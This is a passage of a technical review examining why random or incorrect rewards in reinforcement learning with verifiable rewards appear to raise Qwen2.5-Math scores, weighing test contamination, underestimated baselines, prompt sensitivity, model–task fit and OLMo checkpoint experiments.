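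Wu and colleagues combine this idea with clipping, arguing that a memorized answer has a high probability from the start, so the clip rule reinforces it once the model has learned the format. On 100 MATH-500 problems, the untrained model gave high probabilities to the digits of the final answers, while on ten-step arithmetic its probabilities varied widely. This is weak evidence of memorization, because a worked solution usually makes a simple final answer obvious, whereas a long decimal is hard to predict digit by digit. The objections to the clipping account also apply to this argument.

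Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked inside the network for memorized answers. They first measured perplexity, which is how unexpected a text is to a model. Over 150 steps of training on incorrect labels, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's perplexity fell on the correct MATH-500 answers but rose on the full text of questions and answers. In Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B, both rose. Yan and colleagues think Qwen was forming a shortcut from question to memorized answer and losing some of its general command of language.

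To locate the shortcut, they compared "leaked" questions, which the model got wrong before training and right afterward, with "stable" questions, which it got right both times. Qwen2.5-Math-7B processes text through 28 layers in sequence. Each layer contains an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which many researchers think stores facts.

The researchers first copied internal values from the trained model into the untrained one, a layer at a time, and measured how much accuracy this restored. Copying from the MLPs restored more than copying from attention. Recovery stayed high through layer 20 and dropped sharply at layer 21. They then compared how each layer changed the model's internal state, and found that the changes differed most between leaked and stable questions at layers 18 to 20.

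Another method, the logit lens, translates a middle layer's state into the token the model would produce if it stopped there. On one question whose answer was 4, a signal appeared at layer 19, and the MLP at layer 23 pushed strongly toward "4". In a failed attempt that ended in "3", later MLPs still pushed toward "4", but the signal at layer 19 was weaker. Yan and colleagues conclude that layers 18 to 20 trigger recall and that later layers adapt to the signal.

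### How much depends on the shortcut

Yan and colleagues tested this conclusion by restoring the trained model's original MLP weights in layers 18 to 20. Accuracy fell from 98% to 86% on a set of leaked MATH-500 questions and from 88% to 72% on leaked MinervaMath questions. The same change hardly affected stable questions, and accuracy on the corresponding LiveMathBench questions stayed at 70%.

These layers clearly matter, but the evidence linking them to leaked questions is weaker. Yan and colleagues' definition of leaked questions also includes those the model answered better because it switched to code or stopped repeating itself. They treat MinervaMath as contaminated, yet Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete only one of its 272 questions when given 60% of the text. If resetting the layers lowers scores even more on this test, which shows almost no sign of leakage, the layers may support something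 other than recall.

The MATH-500 figures have a similar problem. Yan and colleagues report that the untrained model already solved 78% of the leaked set, although the set was supposed to contain only questions it had gotten wrong. When they kept the trained weights in layers 18 to 22 and reset everything else, the model scored 46% on MinervaMath, below the untrained model's 50%, so the gain must also depend on changes elsewhere in the network.

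Neither control model, Llama or OLMo, showed Qwen's pattern of recovery. But both had gained almost nothing from spurious rewards, so they had little accuracy to recover, whatever the mechanism. Qwen3-8B is a more useful comparison because it did gain and could complete leaked questions. Its recovery pattern looked like that of Llama and OLMo, and Yan and colleagues attribute this to weaker leakage.

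Their most selective test used a detector that checks layer 19 for signs of a leaked question. When the detector fired, the software halved the activity of 50 neurons in that layer. Among 128 MATH-500 questions where the model's answer had gone from wrong to right, the detector fired on 79, and the model then got 19 of the 128 wrong. The detector never fired on AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench.

On this evidence, about 15% of the new correct answers depended on the shortcut. The true share could be higher, because halving the activity of 50 neurons may leave much of the memory working. It could also be lower, because all 128 answers were correct at first and any disturbance could only reduce the score. The published results do not show how many stable MATH-500 answers the same disturbance would break.

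### Changing the numbers

A model that has only memorized an answer should fail when the numbers in the question change. Shao and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stays accurate under such changes, and they take this as a sign that it learned methods as well as answers. They cite examples and an earlier study in support, but give no overall score.

In *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), twelve doctoral students rewrote 279 of the hardest MATH problems in two ways. The simple versions kept the original method of solution, and the hard versions required a different one. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct scored 58.8% on the originals, 51.6% on the simple versions and 27.2% on the hard ones. On the 115 problems from MATH's test portion, the simple changes lowered its score only from 58.3% to 53.9%, or by five problems. The low score on the hard versions need not be due to leakage,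 since those problems are harder and every model did worse on them.

Huang and colleagues tested the instruction-tuned model, and results for the base model are less favorable to the reply. *VAR-MATH* (Yao, Cheng and Tan, 2025) replaced the constants in the 2023 AMC problems with variables and generated up to five versions of each. Qwen2.5-Math-7B fell from 36.9% on the originals to an average of 22.7% on the new versions. The drop is about twice its margin of sampling error, which suggests that familiarity with the original questions did raise the score. The model solved every version of only 2.0% of the problems, but that figure mostly reflects unreliability, because even without memorization a model that is right 37% of the time would seldom be right five times in a row.

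Yao and colleagues also tested Oat-Zero-7B, a Qwen model trained with reinforcement learning on correct rewards. It scored 65.6% on the original questions and 54.4% on the changed versions, beating Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 28.7 and 31.7 points respectively. Gains from correct rewards can therefore carry over fully to numbers the model has not seen. Yao and colleagues did not test a model trained on random rewards. If such a model's gain on MATH-500 came from stored answers, most of that gain should disappear on the changed versions.

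### Why memory would produce more code

Memorized answers alone also do not explain why spurious rewards made the model write more code, since recalling a number does not require a program. Shao and colleagues emphasize this increase in code again in their ICML 2026 abstract.

Wu and colleagues found that when Qwen completed a partial question, it often went on to give a coherent solution, sometimes with valid Python code. They suggest that the pretraining data contained the test problems along with detailed solutions. A model that recalled such a solution would reproduce its code as well as its answer, so memorization and the use of code overlap as explanations for the higher scores.

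When Shao and colleagues reworded a question, the model switched to prose. This fits the idea that familiar wording triggers the habit, but it doesn't show whether the model had seen that exact question or many similar ones. Correct answers to questions with new numbers favor the idea that it had seen many similar ones.

### Gains where leakage is harder to find

Contamination could explain a large part of the gain on MATH-500. The random-reward run added about 107 correct answers, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 273 of the 500 questions from partial text. These completion rates do not show whether the model improved mainly on the questions it could complete.

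Chen and colleagues point out in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that researchers have found contamination only in test sets, while random rewards also raised accuracy on the DeepScaleR training questions in some of their runs. They believe those questions are uncontaminated because Alibaba's technical report lists none of DeepScaleR's sources by name among its datasets. That inference is not safe, because DeepScaleR draws on AMC and AIME problems, and NuminaMath, which Alibaba lists, contains problems from the same competitions.

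OLMo allows a better check because its training data is public. *Olmo 3*, the Allen Institute's report on its later models, treats leaked test data as one reason spurious rewards can match true ones. For its own reinforcement-learning experiments, the institute therefore released a set of training questions after removing overlaps with the pretraining data. *The Illusion of Reasoning* (2026) notes, however, that the instruction-tuned OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 models were trained on the training portion of the MATH dataset, though not on its test questions.

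Leakage is least able to explain random-reward gains on problems created after the model was trained, which Mao and colleagues found in some OLMo models. Leakage still casts doubt on a large body of research. Of the 46 training studies reviewed in *Checking the Checkers*, 44 used a Qwen model, and for Qwen2.5-Math a higher score on MATH-500 or AIME 2024 may partly measure how well the model has memorized the test.

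## The view that the starting scores were measured too low

Each gain reported so far is the difference between a model's scores before and after training. If the untrained model's score is measured too low, the gain looks too large even when the final score is right. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raised this objection in a 2025 post, *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*. They examined seven widely shared papers, including the random-reward study and Wang and colleagues' paper on training with one example. They found that most of the papers reported a much lower score for the untrained model than its developers or independent testers had measured. In several cases, the reported score after training was lower than the score other testers had measured for the untrained model.

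Chandak and colleagues conclude that better prompts and test settings could have produced much of the improvement without any training. If so, the papers would show that the models had learned to handle the prompts and settings used in the test, which is a much smaller achievement than learning to reason.

### The gains that remain

Shao and colleagues measured Qwen2.5-Math-7B at 49.4% on MATH-500 before training. The critics prefer the figure of 64.3% from *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*. For that paper, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested many models with the same software and chose suitable settings for each. They measured the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B at 51.7%. The one-example study measured that model at 36.0% before training and 73.6% after, according to *Do Recent LLM‑RL Papers Overstate Their Gains?*, in which Baobao Algorithm Notes summarizes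 the critics' post.

The table below recalculates the gains on MATH-500 from the higher starting scores and leaves the final scores as the papers reported them:

| Study and model | Training signal | Reported start | Higher start | After training | Remaining gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random-reward study, Math-7B | Ground truth | 49.4% | 64.3% | 78.5% | 14.2 |
| Same | Majority vote | 49.4% | 64.3% | 76.5% | 12.2 |
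| Same | One example | 49.4% | 64.3% | 75.4% | 11.1 |
| Same | Incorrect label | 49.4% | 64.3% | 73.5% | 9.2 |
| Same | Random | 49.4% | 64.3% | 70.8% | 6.5 |
| Same | Format | 49.4% | 64.3% | 63.2% | −1.1 |
| One-example study, Math-1.5B | One example | 36.0% | 51.7% | 73.6% | 21.9 |

With a higher starting score, the gain from random rewards shrinks from 21.4 points to 6.5, and the gain from format rewards disappears. Ground-truth rewards still raise the score by 7.7 points more than random rewards do, because a higher start lowers both gains equally. But the gain from random rewards is now less than half the gain from ground-truth rewards, down from about three quarters.

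The correction is even larger for the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B. Shao and colleagues reported a starting score of 41.6%, while Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.6%. The best of the five rewards raised the model's score to 76.0%, 11.4 points above the higher starting score. Two of the others added fewer than 17 points each, so those runs ended more than six points below that starting score.

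Baobao Algorithm Notes lists the faults critics allege in the other five papers. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* tested the untrained model in a format it often failed to follow. In the usual boxed-answer format, the untrained model beat the trained one. The paper on INTUITOR, a method that rewards a model's own certainty, gave the untrained model no worked examples. With examples, the untrained model did as well as the trained one or better. Two more papers used very low sampling temperatures, which the critics think lowered the baseline scores. The fifth paper, on self-training, reported starting scores well below those other testers obtained.

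The comparison is somewhat unequal if the untrained model gets worked examples in its prompt and the trained model gets none. Chandak and colleagues admit this, but argue that training that improves reasoning should at least beat adding examples to a prompt, which requires no training.

### How a test can underrate a model

A model can solve a problem and still get no credit for it. This happens most easily to base models, which have had little or no training in following instructions.

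The first problem is the prompt, which usually contains an instruction and a chat template as well as the question. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models did best with a math instruction and their own template, and worse with no template. They note that base models such as Qwen2.5-Math may do better without a template. Using the same prompt for all models can therefore favor some of them.

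The checker then has to find the answer and recognize it. If it looks only inside a box, it will miss a correct answer in the last sentence. If it compares characters instead of values, it will reject 0.5 when the known answer is 1/2. A length limit also lowers scores, because a solution that is cut off usually has no final answer. This especially affects the Qwen2.5-Math models, which often repeat themselves until they reach the limit.

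Sampling temperature controls how strongly the software favors likely tokens. If the network gives token $i$ a score of $z_i$, its probability at temperature $T$ is

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

If two tokens have probabilities of 60% and 40% at a temperature of 1, the first has a probability of about 98% at 0.1, and the software always chooses it at 0. A low temperature makes the result easier to reproduce, but it can also leave a model stuck with a poor opening or repeating itself. A related setting, top-p, restricts the choice to the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to p.

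Ordinary RLVR can fix most of these faults. The model trains with a fixed prompt, checker and length limit, and gets no reward for an answer the checker can't parse. If the final test uses the same setup, only the trained model has learned its requirements.

A random reward doesn't teach the model to write readable answers, since it treats readable and unreadable answers alike. A low baseline explains why there were easy points to gain, but when rewards are random, some mechanism, such as clipping or drift, still has to move the model toward answers that score better.

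### How much the settings matter

Hochlehnert and colleagues measured several of these effects on nine models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, all of which had already had some training in reasoning:

| What changed | Largest reported effect |
|---|---|
| Random seed | 15 points on AIME 2024, 13 on AMC 2023 |
| Temperature, from 0 to 1 | 15 points |
| Top-p, from 0 to 1 | 8 points |
| Computer cluster | 8 points on AIME 2024 |
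| Testing software | 4.5 points on AIME 2024 |

The random seed affects only which tokens the software draws, yet it can change an AIME score by more than the improvement many papers claim. The AMC 2023 set in these tests has 40 questions and AIME 2024 has 30, so one or two lucky answers can noticeably raise a score. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging at least ten runs on tests of this size. Using a different computer can also change the score, because small differences in arithmetic may change one token, which may then change the tokens after it.

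The two starting scores for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 differ by 14.9 points. Random variation between runs does not explain this gap, because the model's score had a standard deviation of only 0.5 points over three runs. The figure for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B is less certain. Its standard deviation was 5.5 points, so the 21.9 points that remain for the one-example study could be off by several points.

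Standard settings don't guarantee a fair score either. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B at 3.3% on MATH-500 and its instruction-tuned version at 57.5%. Instruction tuning may have taught the model some mathematics, but a gap this large suggests that the base model also failed to present answers in a usable form.

### A gain from placeholder text

Shao and colleagues had used the prompt that Alibaba supplies for the Qwen2.5-Math models, so their low baseline was not due to an odd choice of instruction. When they tried other prompts on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, every one raised its MATH-500 score. They also recorded how many answers the checker could read. The last column below divides the score by that share, on the assumption that unreadable answers counted as wrong:

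| Prompt | Score | Readable answers | Accuracy on readable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen default | 49.4% | 78.9% | 62.6% |
| "Math Problem:" before the question | 55.8% | 72.1% | 77.4% |
| Hochlehnert group's prompt | 61.6% | 93.1% | 66.2% |
| SimpleRL-Zoo's prompt | 63.2% | 85.4% | 74.0% |
| Placeholder text | 68.8% | 84.1% | 81.8% |

The SimpleRL-Zoo prompt, from another research group, contains the Qwen default's instruction to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box. The default puts this instruction in the system prompt, a message that comes before the user's, while SimpleRL-Zoo puts it after the question and uses a generic system prompt. These changes raised the score by 13.8 points.

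The placeholder text "lorem ipsum", scrambled Latin that designers use to fill a page, raised the score by 19.4 points with no training, even though it has nothing to do with mathematics and doesn't include an instruction to box the answer. Shao and colleagues named it a "spurious prompt" and asked whether the effect was a feature or a bug.

Better formatting accounts for little of this gain. The share of readable answers rose by 5.2 points, which would add only 3.3 points to the score at the original accuracy of 62.6%. The other 16 points came from higher accuracy on the readable answers. The "Math Problem:" prompt raised the score even though it made fewer answers readable. The critics are therefore right that this model's baseline depends heavily on the prompt, but formatting is probably not the main reason.

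The placeholder also added more points than the forced Python opening, which added 15.0. The placeholder might lead the model to write more code, and counting the programs the model writes under each prompt would show whether this happens.

Shao and colleagues presented the placeholder because it worked so well, and they caution that randomly picked prompts don't always help. The 19.4-point gain shows how far a prompt can raise this model's score, but not how much irrelevant text would raise it on average.

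### When a prompt does as well as training

After training with random rewards, the model scored 70.8%, 2.0 points above its score with the placeholder. The difference is ten questions out of 500, too few to show that training did better. The model could therefore score almost as well with its original parameters.

The two methods could still have helped on different questions, but at least some of their gains must overlap. If the gains were entirely separate, using both methods would bring the model to 90.2% (49.4 + 19.4 + 21.4). That seems far too high, since Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version scored only 82.9% in Hochlehnert and colleagues' tests.

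Shao and colleagues tested this more directly by training the model with each of the five prompts, using ground-truth, format and random rewards, and testing it with the same prompt used in training. Models trained with the Qwen default, "Math Problem:" and SimpleRL-Zoo prompts ended with similar scores, despite starting as much as 13.8 points apart. Shao and colleagues conjecture that RLVR easily brings out most of the behaviors that a prompt can bring out, and that it can bring out others as well.

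Spurious Rewards describes its results as robust across prompts. That is fair if it refers to the scores after training, but the gains can't be equally robust, because runs that start 13.8 points apart and finish at the same score have gains that differ by 13.8 points. In the main experiments, the model reached 65.0% with random rewards and 78.2% with ground-truth rewards by step 150. If the SimpleRL-Zoo runs ended at about the same levels, random rewards added only about two points to the 63.2% start, while ground-truth rewards added about 15. A longer run might have added more.

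Qwen2.5-Math-7B may perform unusually badly with the default prompt, so that many changes to the prompt's wording or the model's parameters improve its score. This would fit the drift explanation, which holds that random updates help because the model starts with parameters that score lower than nearby settings. It would also explain why random rewards do little for models whose usual prompt already suits them. Nobody has tested whether sensitivity to prompts predicts the gain from random rewards across many models.

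### Measuring before and after in the same way

The table of remaining gains is also weak because it subtracts one group's starting score from another group's final score. A more lenient test might raise the trained model's score too, and if it raised both scores equally, the original gain of 21.4 points would be correct. Shao and colleagues used the same prompt and checker before and after training, so their model's score did rise by that amount under those conditions.

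The more generous test probably would not add as much to the trained models. An extra 14.9 points would put the ground-truth model at 93.4% and the random-reward model at 85.7%, both above the 82.9% of Alibaba's instruction-tuned version. The test might still add a smaller amount, so the true gain from random rewards over a well-prompted start could be somewhat more than 6.5 points.

The critics also use Alibaba's published results as a reference point, but these don't show that either disputed score is wrong. Alibaba's technical report gives Qwen2.5-Math-7B 55.4%, which lies between the two. That score was measured with four worked examples, on the full MATH test of 5,000 problems rather than the 500-problem selection.

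Hochlehnert and colleagues avoided the problem by testing untrained and trained models in the same way. The three middle rows are versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that other groups had trained with rewards for correct answers:

| Model | MATH-500 | MinervaMath | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 64.3% | 17.3% | 20.7% | 8.7% |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | 76.9% | 30.1% | 22.7% | 10.7% |
| LIMR | 76.5% | 34.9% | 30.7% | 7.8% |
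| Oat-Zero | 79.4% | 34.4% | 28.0% | 8.8% |
| Alibaba's instruction-tuned version | 82.9% | 35.0% | 15.7% | 10.7% |

Correct rewards still added 12 to 15 points on MATH-500 and 13 to 18 on MinervaMath. The claim that ordinary RLVR improves this model therefore holds against a fair baseline, although the gain on MATH-500 was only about half what Shao and colleagues reported. On AIME 2025, the changes ranged from a loss of 0.9 points to a gain of 2.0, all well within the variation between runs. Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret the contrast with AIME 2024 as a sign of overfitting to older tests. Leaked questions could also produce this pattern.

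### Later checks

A gain can also be overstated because the score after training was measured too high. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, retested published models after training, averaging 32 attempts per question. For six of the seven models they tested on AIME 2024, the published score was higher than theirs. The largest difference was for Open-RS3, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, whose score fell from 46.7% to 30.9%. Hochlehnert and colleagues had measured it at 29.7% and its starting model at 28.7%, a gain of one point, whereas the original paper had reported a gain of more than ten.

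Some corrections raised scores and others lowered them. Tu and colleagues measured one model at 85.7% on AMC 2023, compared with a published score of 79.3%. They warn that some of the differences come from comparing different kinds of scores, such as the score from a single attempt with an average over many.

They also suggest comparing two models only on questions both answered, to separate gains in accuracy from gains in the number of questions answered. In a test of factual knowledge, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct gave no usable answer to 2,492 questions, while a reasoning model of the same size trained with reinforcement learning left only 63 unanswered. On the questions both answered, their accuracy was 17.4% and 17.1%, respectively. The same comparison for Qwen2.5-Math-7B would show how much random rewards improved the solutions the checker could already parse.

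The one-example result holds up fairly well. After training on one question, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 73.6%. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 73.5% for Oat-Zero's version of the same model, which had trained on many questions. The two scores come from different tests, but they suggest that one question can produce much of the gain of a large training set.

The claim that random rewards nearly match correct ones does not hold up. With a good prompt, random rewards could raise Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by anywhere from about two points to somewhat more than 6.5. Shao and colleagues now partly agree with their critics. In their revised abstract of February 2026, they write that large gains from random rewards on Qwen models "do not reflect genuine capability improvements", but they still measure the gains there from the starting score of 49.4%.

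## The view that the state of the starting model decides who gains

Prompts and test settings affect how much ability a model shows before training. Several researchers think a model's existing ability decides whether it gains from random rewards. If they are right, the divide between Qwen and the other families depends partly on the tasks researchers chose. A Llama model should gain on a task it already does well, and a Qwen model should not gain on one it does badly.

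### Familiar and unfamiliar tasks

*Mirage or Method?* tested this prediction on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Wu, Wang and colleagues trained the models with DAPO, the GRPO variant with separate clip limits. For math they used the DeepScaleR questions, and for logic they used easy puzzles from SynLogic, which has 35 types of computer-generated puzzle. They evaluated the models on three math tests and a range of logic tests, including SynLogic, BBH (a set of multi-step reasoning tasks) and the five sections of KOR-Bench, which its designers meant to depend little on prior knowledge.

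Their hypothesis is that random rewards help when there is strong "model–task alignment", meaning that the model's existing abilities fit the task. They measure this by pass@k before training. For each problem they sample n answers, count the c correct ones, and calculate

$$\text{pass@}k=\mathbb{E}\left[1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right]$$

The fraction is the chance that k answers drawn from the n are all wrong. If two of 16 answers are correct, pass@1 is 12.5% and pass@4 is 45%.

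By this measure, Qwen was strong on math and Llama was weak. Both were strong on KOR-Bench's Operation and Counterfactual sections and weak on the other logic tests. The Operation section is especially useful because it shows no sign of leakage. Given 80% of each Operation question, neither model could complete any of them word for word, whereas Qwen2.5-7B completed 40.2% of the MATH-500 questions.

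| Model and test | Alignment | Start | Correct rewards | Random rewards | Incorrect labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH-500 | strong | 40.8% | 71.0% | 57.5% | 57.0% |
| Qwen, Operation | strong | 27.2% | 82.4% | 53.6% | 60.8% |
| Qwen, Counterfactual | strong | 17.2% | 79.6% | 30.8% | 12.8% |
| Qwen, SynLogic | weak | 1.5% | 42.6% | 10.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen, BBH | weak | 45.2% | 62.7% | 32.7% | 30.3% |
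| Llama, Operation | strong | 60.4% | 76.0% | 69.2% | 70.0% |
| Llama, Counterfactual | strong | 86.4% | 88.8% | 87.2% | 83.2% |
| Llama, MATH-500 | weak | 32.5% | 38.6% | 26.8% | 26.4% |

The changes in score varied more with the combination of model and task than with the model family. Random rewards raised Qwen's Operation score by 26.4 points, a larger gain than on MATH-500, but lowered its BBH score by 12.5. Llama lost 5.7 points on MATH-500 but gained 8.8 on Operation. Wu, Wang and colleagues conclude that leaked questions are not necessary for the effect.

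The results fit the hypothesis less closely than claimed. Random rewards raised Qwen's score by 8.7 points on SynLogic, where its alignment is classed as weak, almost exactly as much as they raised Llama's on Operation. Incorrect labels lowered both models' Counterfactual scores despite strong alignment. Ordinary starting scores don't separate the two classes either, since Qwen scored higher on BBH than on any other test in the table. The hypothesis depends entirely on pass@k, and classing alignment as strong or weak doesn't establish how high pass@k must be before random rewards help.

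All the logic scores for a given model and reward also seem to come from a single trained model. If so, the same random-reward run made Qwen better at Operation and worse at BBH, and another run might have done the reverse. Gan and Isola found that the random changes that helped most on one task tended to hurt on others. Part of the Operation gain may come from better formatting, because a reward for format alone raised Llama's Operation score by 8.4 points, nearly as much as random rewards did.

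Other forms of weak supervision produced a similar pattern. TTRL, which rewards agreement with the model's most common answer, added 28.4 points for Qwen and 23.2 for Llama on Operation, but at most 0.3 for either model on SynLogic. Training on one or two logic puzzles raised Llama's Operation score by 8.8 to 13.2 points and left its SynLogic score unchanged. When Wu, Wang and colleagues penalized wrong answers without rewarding right ones, Qwen reached 68.7% on MATH-500 but did not improve on SynLogic. Rewarding only right answers raised its SynLogic score to 24.8%.

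TTRL on Llama is an exception. It added 8.7 points on MATH-500, where Llama is supposedly weak, while correct rewards added 6.1. TTRL trains on the test questions, which may have given it an advantage. Even so, only training that rewarded correct answers, with or without penalties for wrong ones, produced large gains on SynLogic for both models. This supports the view that weak signals mostly draw on what a model can already do.

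### Larger and distilled models

Chen and colleagues tried random rewards on a wider range of models in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. With clipping on, the distilled model R1-Distill-Llama-8B gained about as much on MATH-500 as Qwen2.5-Math-7B had. With clipping off, R1-Distill-Llama-8B's score rose before its run collapsed. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained much less. Shao and colleagues had seen that model improve, but only after about 100 steps with little change.

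On the past AIME problems, the distilled Llama and QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team, improved steadily in the early passes through the data, whereas Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score had resembled a random walk. Chen and colleagues infer that a model is more likely to gain when it is strong relative to the difficulty of its training questions.

They also conclude that contamination does not explain the gains, but the distilled Llama is poor evidence for this. They report that both its base model and the teacher whose solutions it learned from show contamination on MATH-500, so it may have inherited memorized answers from either. In an appendix, however, they describe the Llama and QwQ families as uncontaminated. The weak result for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B suggests that contamination is not enough to produce a large gain, but it does not show that the distilled model improved without contamination.

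### A group of 16 answers

To explain why strong models gain, Chen and colleagues calculate how much random rewards interfere with the training signal that correct rewards would give. They subtract the group's mean from each reward but skip the division by the standard deviation.

Suppose that 12 of 16 rollouts are correct. With correct rewards, the mean reward is 0.75, so each correct rollout gets +0.25, for a total push of +3. Now suppose that coin tosses give a reward to seven of the 12 correct rollouts and one of the four wrong ones. The mean reward is then 0.5, so seven correct rollouts get +0.5 and five get −0.5, for a total push of +1. Chen and colleagues call this loss of 2 the damage, Δ.

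For a group of G rollouts with n correct ones, they derive its average and variance over all possible coin tosses:

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta]=\frac{n(G-n)}{G},\qquad \mathrm{Var}(\Delta)=\frac{n(G-n)}{4G}$$

With 12 correct out of 16, the average damage is 12 × 4/16, or 3. But 3 is also the whole push that correct rewards would have given. On average, then, random rewards leave no push toward correct answers at all, and the same is true for every other number of correct rollouts:

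| Correct rollouts out of 16 | Push from correct rewards | Average damage | Average push left | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0 | 0.87 |
| 8 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 12 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0 | 0.87 |
| 15 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0 | 0.48 |

The formula can't predict that a strong model will gain. Damage is low for a model that is nearly always right because correct rewards would have taught it little anyway. The formula is also symmetric, so it gives the same damage for a model with four correct answers as for one with 12.

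It does predict how much the push varies from one group to the next. A model that is right nearly every time should have a steadier training curve than one that is right half the time. Chen and colleagues did see steadier curves near 70% accuracy than near 50%, but by their formula the standard deviation is only about 8% smaller at 70%, which seems too little to explain a difference they describe as substantial.

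They add that random rewards cause a less harmful kind of error in strong models. When 12 rollouts are correct, coin tosses leave about six correct answers unrewarded and reward about two wrong ones. In 96% of such groups, unrewarded correct answers outnumber rewarded wrong ones. Yet their proof gives the same average damage, 3, whichever error is more common, so the pattern across models still needs an explanation. Gan and Isola's finding that random changes do less harm to large models would fit the result for QwQ-32B, but not the contrast between the distilled Llama and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which are about the same size.

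### One model at 37 points in its training

Comparing model families means varying the training data, the architecture and the developer's methods all at once. Mao and colleagues instead followed one model, OLMo-2-1124-7B, through its development. They used 37 of the checkpoints (copies saved during training) that the Allen Institute has released. Twenty-five come from pretraining, which used mostly web text and ended after 3,896 billion tokens. The other twelve come from mid-training, in which the developers trained the model on up to 50 billion more tokens of selected text, including grade-school math problems.

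Mao and colleagues generated 1,000 arithmetic word problems from templates and kept 200 for evaluation. In one problem, Victor pays $84 for three pages at $8 each, and the model has to work out the change. The problems were new, so the model is unlikely to have memorized their answers. But it had practiced similar problems in mid-training, and the training and test problems can share templates.

Each run made 500 updates with GRPO. Each update used four answers to a single question, whereas Shao and colleagues used 128 rollouts per update, so chance affected each update much more. The runs trained only a small set of added parameters, a common way to save memory. At each checkpoint, Mao and colleagues ran random rewards with eight seeds and correct rewards with four.

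They describe three stages, which these checkpoints illustrate:

| Stage | Checkpoint | Start | Correct rewards, mean (best) | Random rewards, mean (best) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dormant | 34 billion tokens | 0.5% | 0.9% (2.0%) | 1.0% (2.0%) |
| Receptive | 3,896 billion tokens, end of pretraining | 2.5% | 82.0% (90.5%) | 6.8% (13.0%) |
| Autodidactic | 5 billion tokens into mid-training | 13.5% | 99.4% (100%) | 40.3% (77.5%) |

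A dormant checkpoint learns almost nothing from either correct or random rewards. A receptive checkpoint learns only from correct rewards. At the autodidactic (self-taught) stage, random rewards can also produce large gains.

A checkpoint's starting score is a poor guide to how it responds to training with rewards. The model scored 3.5% after 462 billion tokens and again after 839 billion. Correct rewards raised the earlier checkpoint to an average of 5.3%, with a best run of 8.5%, and the later one to an average of 31.1%, with a best run of 55.0%. Between the two checkpoints, the model had changed in a way that helped it learn the task but did not yet show in its answers.

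Mao and colleagues saw a similar order when they replaced reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on worked solutions. Full solutions began to help at earlier checkpoints than solutions with the numbers hidden. That would suggest a change in the model itself, independent of GRPO, but the comparison is rough because the two kinds of training had different budgets and the researchers chose the scores differently.

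### Average runs beside the best ones

The last stage looks less orderly across all twelve mid-training checkpoints. The average gain from random rewards at each checkpoint ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points at only three (5, 21 and 42 billion tokens). The average over all twelve was 3.7 points, pulled up by a few very large gains. Of the 96 runs, 40 ended above their checkpoint's starting score, 55 below it and one level with it.

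Even so, mid-training made a large gain possible, though a typical run still ended below its starting score. Fifteen of these 96 runs finished at 50% or higher, while none of the 200 random-reward runs from pretraining checkpoints did. Correct rewards were far more reliable, taking 45 of 48 mid-training runs above 90%.

High scores often didn't last. Thirty-five of the 96 random-reward runs reached 50% in a scheduled test, but 20 of them ended below it. In a separate experiment, Mao and colleagues gave correct rewards for 50 steps and random rewards for the next 450. Two of the five runs reached 78.5% and 90.5% after 100 steps, then fell to 1.0% and 3.0%. Shao and colleagues had found that continued random rewards did not lower a high score. The much noisier updates in Mao and colleagues' experiments may explain the difference.

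The gap between best and average runs is even wider on other tasks. In a lookup test, the model read facts about invented people and had to work out where one of them lived. The best random-reward runs scored between 35% and 81% at the four mid-training checkpoints tested, but the average scores were 7 to 37 points below the starting scores at all four. On Python programming problems, the best random-reward run solved 19.0%, but no checkpoint gained more than 2.4 points on average. On average, random rewards mostly damaged the lookup skill and barely affected programming, although a chart of the best runs makes it look as if the later checkpoints taught themselves both tasks.

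Results from two other models were mixed. A late mid-training checkpoint of OLMo 3 rose from 30.0% to an average of 47.7% on the arithmetic problems, with a best run of 90.0%, while an early one fell from 18.0% to 14.1%. The last tested checkpoint of SmolLM2, which has 1.7 billion parameters, started at 3.0% and reached 54% and 78% with correct rewards, but averaged only 4.7% with random ones.

These experiments also bear on the dispute over clipping. In an early set of 55 runs, no token passed the clip limits, yet random rewards raised the score by more than ten points in five of the 15 runs that used groups of four. None of the 15 runs with groups of eight gained that much.

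### When the checker reads the wrong number

The starting scores in this study are open to the same objection as Qwen's. Some checkpoints answered a question and then invented another one. If the checker found no marked answer, it took the last number in the text, which could belong to the invented question.

Mao and colleagues therefore tried a second rule that ignores everything after the model starts a new question. Under this rule, the checkpoint from the end of pretraining scored 41.5% instead of 2.5%, and the checkpoint from 5 billion tokens into mid-training scored 14.5% instead of 13.5%. This reverses their original ranking. It also means that about half of the 79.5-point gain from correct rewards at the receptive stage could come from learning to stop after the answer.

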